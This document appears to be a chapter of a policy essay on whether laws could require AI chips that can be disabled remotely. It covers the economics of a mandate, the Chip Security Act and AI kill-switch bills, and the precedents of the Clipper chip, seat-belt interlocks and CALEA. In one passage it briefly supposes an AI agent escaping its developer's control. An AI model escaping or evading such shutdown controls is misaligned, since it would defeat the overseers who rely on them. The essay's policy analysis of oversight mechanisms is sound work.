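In the earlier example of two AI companies, each could expect to gain $3.3 billion by keeping ordinary chips while the other bought disableable ones. A law that bound both would remove that option, so either both would have disableable chips or neither would. Having them would be worth V − $3.1 billion to each company, where V is the value it places on a working pause button. If V were $5 billion, the law would leave each company $1.9 billion better off, although neither would have bought the chips without it. If V were only $1 billion, each would lose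 $2.1 billion and would probably lobby against the law.

A law would also help operators pass the cost on to customers. An operator that estimated a 5% yearly chance of a pause would have to charge 5.8% more rent to make up for the expected loss. Customers would go elsewhere if only that operator's chips had the lock, but most would have to pay the higher rent if all its competitors had the same chips.

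A legal mandate would not reduce the expected loss, which is about 5.5% of a chip's lifetime earnings. The mandate might raise that loss, because a government that had fought for the power to pause chips would seem more willing to use it. An owner with large debts could still go bankrupt in a long pause, and suppliers not covered by the law would still tempt any buyer that expected to be cut off.

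Which chips a law covers depends on whether it regulates their export, sale, manufacture or operation. A rule about exports or sales would miss some new chips, and even a rule about manufacture would miss those already running. A rule about operation would cover old chips too, but only in countries that adopted it. If those countries held 80% of the world's computing power, a pause could cut the total by at most 80%, which is less than Buterin's minimum.

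### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would apply to exports. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version in May 2025, and the Senate has a companion bill. The first version would have required advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported. Exporters would have had to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

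The original bill also ordered a study of further mechanisms, but did not require chips to have them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, these could check a chip's workload, reduce its performance or disable it with a kill switch.

On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the bill new urgency, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) noted.

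The committee's version lets the Commerce Department require location software, periodic audits at the customer's site, or a certificate from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips. The audits and certificates would let sites without an internet connection comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original and finds that most of the deadlines moved later.

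| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce sets rules for reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce finishes its study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the study |

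If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. Rehman, who wants a stricter law and has no legal training, also objects that audits would be periodic instead of random, so a dishonest owner could move smuggled chips before inspectors came. Huizenga's June amendment weakened the reporting rule further (House Rules Committee, 2026). The March text required Commerce's regulations to include a duty to report, but under the amendment they "may include" one.

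Under a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the revised bill also can't be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing is the region locking that Ansari describes. The clause would make it hard for the Commerce Department to use this law to impose a lock after its study, but a chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in a later law. The Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore goes too far in concluding that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

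### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mainly want to stop smuggling. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the US needed confidence that its exports wouldn't end up with the Chinese military. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to vote for the bill.

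Supporters also offer buyers a possible reward. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) includes the hope that better detection of smuggling would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The bill doesn't promise those shipments, so a foreign buyer would accept the check before knowing whether it would get more chips.

Opponents argue that the mechanisms would create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit and make American chips less competitive. They also say the technology isn't ready. Trade associations wanted proof that it worked at a global scale before any law took effect. The Action Fund replied that nobody can prove this without deploying it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

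Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) retells the interview. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so the account depends on the memory of one of the bill's supporters. But it fits other evidence: the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia already sells chips that can prove their configuration to a distant server.

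### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In July 2026 they moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's chip rules.

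In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep an earlier export measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence bill.

The politics changed in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). A few opponents still objected publicly. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill that would not harm the chip industry.

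By the end of the month Huang was back as chief executive and Nvidia had changed course. On 30 November it announced that specialist clouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, previously optional, to show where their GPUs were. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed US government audits and that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 2% of the AI chips Nvidia made in 2025. Nvidia said the purpose was to help fight "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

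On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval that supporters needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the other bills would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill and last-minute changes were still possible.

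### From tracking to disabling

Congress has come close to requiring a check that leaves every chip running, but only after more than 18 months, a smuggling indictment and a spy scandal. During that time, the proposed deadlines doubled and several duties became optional. A law requiring chips that stop without periodic outside approval would directly threaten buyers' income, so it would probably meet stronger resistance.

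The industry's objections to tracking are only a partial guide to how it would respond to a lock. Location checks can run as a software update, so "potentially infeasible" was a weak argument, and Nvidia's engineers apparently knew it. The same objection would be stronger against Petrie's embedded off-switch, which nobody has built into a real accelerator. The argument about hackers would be stronger too, because an attack on a lock could shut chips down, while an attack on a location check could only hide a chip or make it appear to be in the wrong place.

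Nvidia's reversal also shows that a supplier can drop its resistance quickly. The company imposed tracking on some customers before any law required it, within weeks of a scandal that had threatened its relations with Washington. A serious accident caused by an AI system might similarly lead suppliers to accept the lock.

A harder problem for Buterin's idea is that the Chip Security Act's supporters have promised not to disable anything. When Nvidia said it wanted no kill switches in its chips, the Action Fund replied, "Neither do we." That promise made the bill easier to support. If the organisations and lawmakers behind the bill later backed a lock, they would have to explain why they changed their minds, and foreign buyers who had accepted tracking on those terms would have reason to feel misled.

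Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip could connect only after its licence was verified. This would be the first proposal in Congress to make permission a condition of using a chip. How much it would alarm buyers depends on how often the check happens. A single check at installation would resemble registering a car. If owners had to renew the licence every week, it would work like a periodic approval, and they would want to know who could refuse it, for what reasons and with how much notice.

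### Laws to shut down models

In July 2026, members of both parties in the House introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle or shut down a model in an emergency. It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a system into misbehaving. Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). The bill appears to be the AI Kill Switch Act, under which developers would keep and operate the switch themselves.

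The Senate has its own bill, S. 5417, and on 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order meant to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) group these proposals as attempts to require a way to rapidly interrupt an AI system or restrict what it does. Some would also let officials order such an interruption or restriction.

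| Measure | What it acts on | Could it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Exported chips | No, it only checks where they are |
| Foster's planned bill | Advanced GPUs in use | Yes, if the owner has no valid licence |
| House shutdown bill | Costly models and their developers | Only if the developer switches off its own machines |
| Senate bill S. 5417 | AI systems, as Feldgoise and colleagues describe it | Nothing in that description calls for a lock in the chip |
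| California's order | Mainly the state's own agencies | No, because a governor's order can't by itself make chip firms add a lock |

None of the three shutdown proposals seems to need a special chip. Feldgoise and colleagues describe many ways to interrupt an AI system, from blocking its network connections to cutting a data centre's power. They advise officials to find the least disruptive action that would end an incident, and to work out in advance who controls it. Blocking an account might be enough to stop a criminal, while an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control might require several broader measures at once. Buterin's button offers only one action, which is about as disruptive as any could be.

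Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants already install emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when conditions become dangerous. But a refinery's system stops only one plant and protects that plant from its own faults. The owner of a well-run data centre would get no such protection from a lock that stopped its chips because of somebody else's AI.

Supporters of a pause might still want chips that enforce it, because a large developer could earn more by ignoring an order than it would pay in fines under the House bill. At Nscale's average price, a gigawatt of chips earns about $37 million a day, so this could be true for a developer using more than about 540 megawatts. Courts could add other penalties, though, and few American companies would openly defy the government. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving a letter. Companies that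 hide what they are doing or operate in a country with no such law pose a greater risk.

If Congress did pass a shutdown law, the lock would be easier to accept because it would add less risk. Suppose the law alone created a 4% yearly chance of an 18-month stop, and the lock raised it to 5%. By the earlier formula, the lock would then raise the expected loss from 4.5% of lifetime earnings to 5.5%. That increase of about one percentage point is roughly $0.7 million for a megawatt at Nscale's price, compared with $3.7 million without the law.

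### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried before to put a control inside electronic equipment. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Every chip had its own key, which the government would split between two of its agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen to the calls.

Clipper was never compulsory for private buyers. The government relied on incentives much like those that CNAS and Burga propose for AI chips. It adopted the design as a standard for its own agencies, bought thousands of telephone devices that contained it, and made those devices easier to export than other products with strong encryption.

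Hardly anyone else wanted one. Technology companies and civil liberties groups campaigned against the chip, and 80% of Americans opposed it in a 1994 Time/CNN poll after pollsters explained what it was. Anyone who wanted privacy could download PGP, a free encryption program for which the government had no key. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the chip's wiretapping feature while keeping the encryption. The scheme was defunct by 1996.

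The Action Fund argues that location checks are different because they reveal nothing about a customer's data and the companies would run them. That is a fair argument for tracking. A chip that can be disabled remotely wouldn't expose data either, but it would share Clipper's main commercial weakness, which is that a third party holds a key the customer can't revoke.

The episode is evidence about persuasion more than about mandates. Escape would also be harder for AI developers than it was then, because anybody could copy an encryption program for free, whereas Huawei can supply at most a few percent as many accelerators as Nvidia.

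### The seat-belt interlock

For about a year, US regulators required most 1974-model cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passenger had fastened their seat belts. Carmakers could have installed automatic protection such as airbags instead, but almost all chose the interlock, which was cheaper.

Far more people wore belts in cars with the device than in the previous year's models, but drivers hated it. A faulty sensor, or a dog or bag of groceries on the passenger seat, could stop a car from starting. Many owners disconnected the device.

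Congress took their side. In August 1974, the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, and in October President Gerald Ford signed a law that still bars regulators from requiring interlocks. Drivers came to wear belts anyway after states began in 1984 to fine people who didn't, and about nine in ten now wear them.

The breath-test interlock is one kind of engine lock that has lasted. Every US state allows or requires courts or officials to order it for at least some people caught driving drunk. Voters seem much more willing to accept locks for people who have broken the law than locks for everyone. This counts in favour of Petrie's designs for AI chips and against Buterin's common signature, which applies equally to a careful hospital and a reckless developer.

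### The wiretap law

In October 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Digital exchanges and mobile phones had made wiretapping harder, so the law required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap when legally authorised. Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment installed by the start of 1995. The companies usually had to pay for newer equipment themselves.

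The companies complained that the money was too little and argued with the FBI for years about technical standards. Regulators postponed the main deadline from October 1998 to June 2000, and some of the disputes went to court. But the companies complied, and CALEA is still in force after 32 years. Its rules now also cover broadband providers and many internet telephone services.

The wiretap law has survived even though the hacking its critics worried about eventually happened. In 2024, US officials disclosed that a group linked to China had broken into several American telephone companies, and the intruders reportedly reached systems used for wiretaps. The industry's warnings about hackers and AI chips may prove just as accurate without getting a law repealed.

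### Why only one of these rules lasted

A legal mandate can fail even when it covers nearly a whole market. CALEA applied to every telephone company, so none could avoid it by changing suppliers, whereas customers could choose alternatives to the Clipper chip. But the seat-belt interlock requirement also covered almost every new car, and it still failed.

CALEA also gave customers nothing to complain about, because a tapped telephone works normally. Each company kept some control, since a tap at its exchange can legally start only with the help of one of its employees, and officials couldn't dictate how the equipment was designed. By contrast, innocent people noticed the interlock because it stopped them from driving.

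A mandate for disableable chips would resemble CALEA while approvals arrived on time, because owners would notice nothing. After a lapse it would resemble the interlock, except that owners might have to wait days for a signature. Whether the mandate survived politically could therefore depend on how reliable the key holders were in its first few years. If all three of Buterin's bodies had to sign each week, and each independently missed one week in 1,000, the chance of at least one worldwide stop within three years would be 37%. If two signatures were enough, and a tenth of the failures hit all three bodies at once, the chance would be under 2%.

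Few companies buy accelerators in bulk, so Congress would at first hear from a handful of very rich companies rather than the millions of angry owners it heard from in 1974. If the chips stopped for a long time, it would also hear from the people who use those companies' services.

CALEA's payments offer a partial model. A chip law could pay owners to add a lock to chips they bought before a certain date, while later buyers would factor the lock into the price they were willing to pay. But CALEA paid to modify equipment that then kept working. Compensating owners for a full pause would cost about $38,000 a chip, so the $500 million authorized under CALEA would cover only about 13,000 chips. Buyers would be most reassured by the role CALEA gives a company's own staff, and a shutdown law that orders operators to act would preserve that role better than a lock would.

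A repeal would also be harder to carry out for chips than it was for cars. In 1974 a mechanic could disconnect the interlock, but a chip with Petrie's embedded off-switch would still need signatures after the law was repealed. If the key holder closed, the chips would stop permanently. Under Buterin's scheme, the three bodies could each publish 20 years of weekly signatures in advance, or 1,040 per body. Petrie's main design requires a signature on each new random number, which can't be produced in advance, so somebody would have to keep a signing server running for as long as anyone used the chips. A careful buyer would want the mandate to specify who would run and pay for that server.
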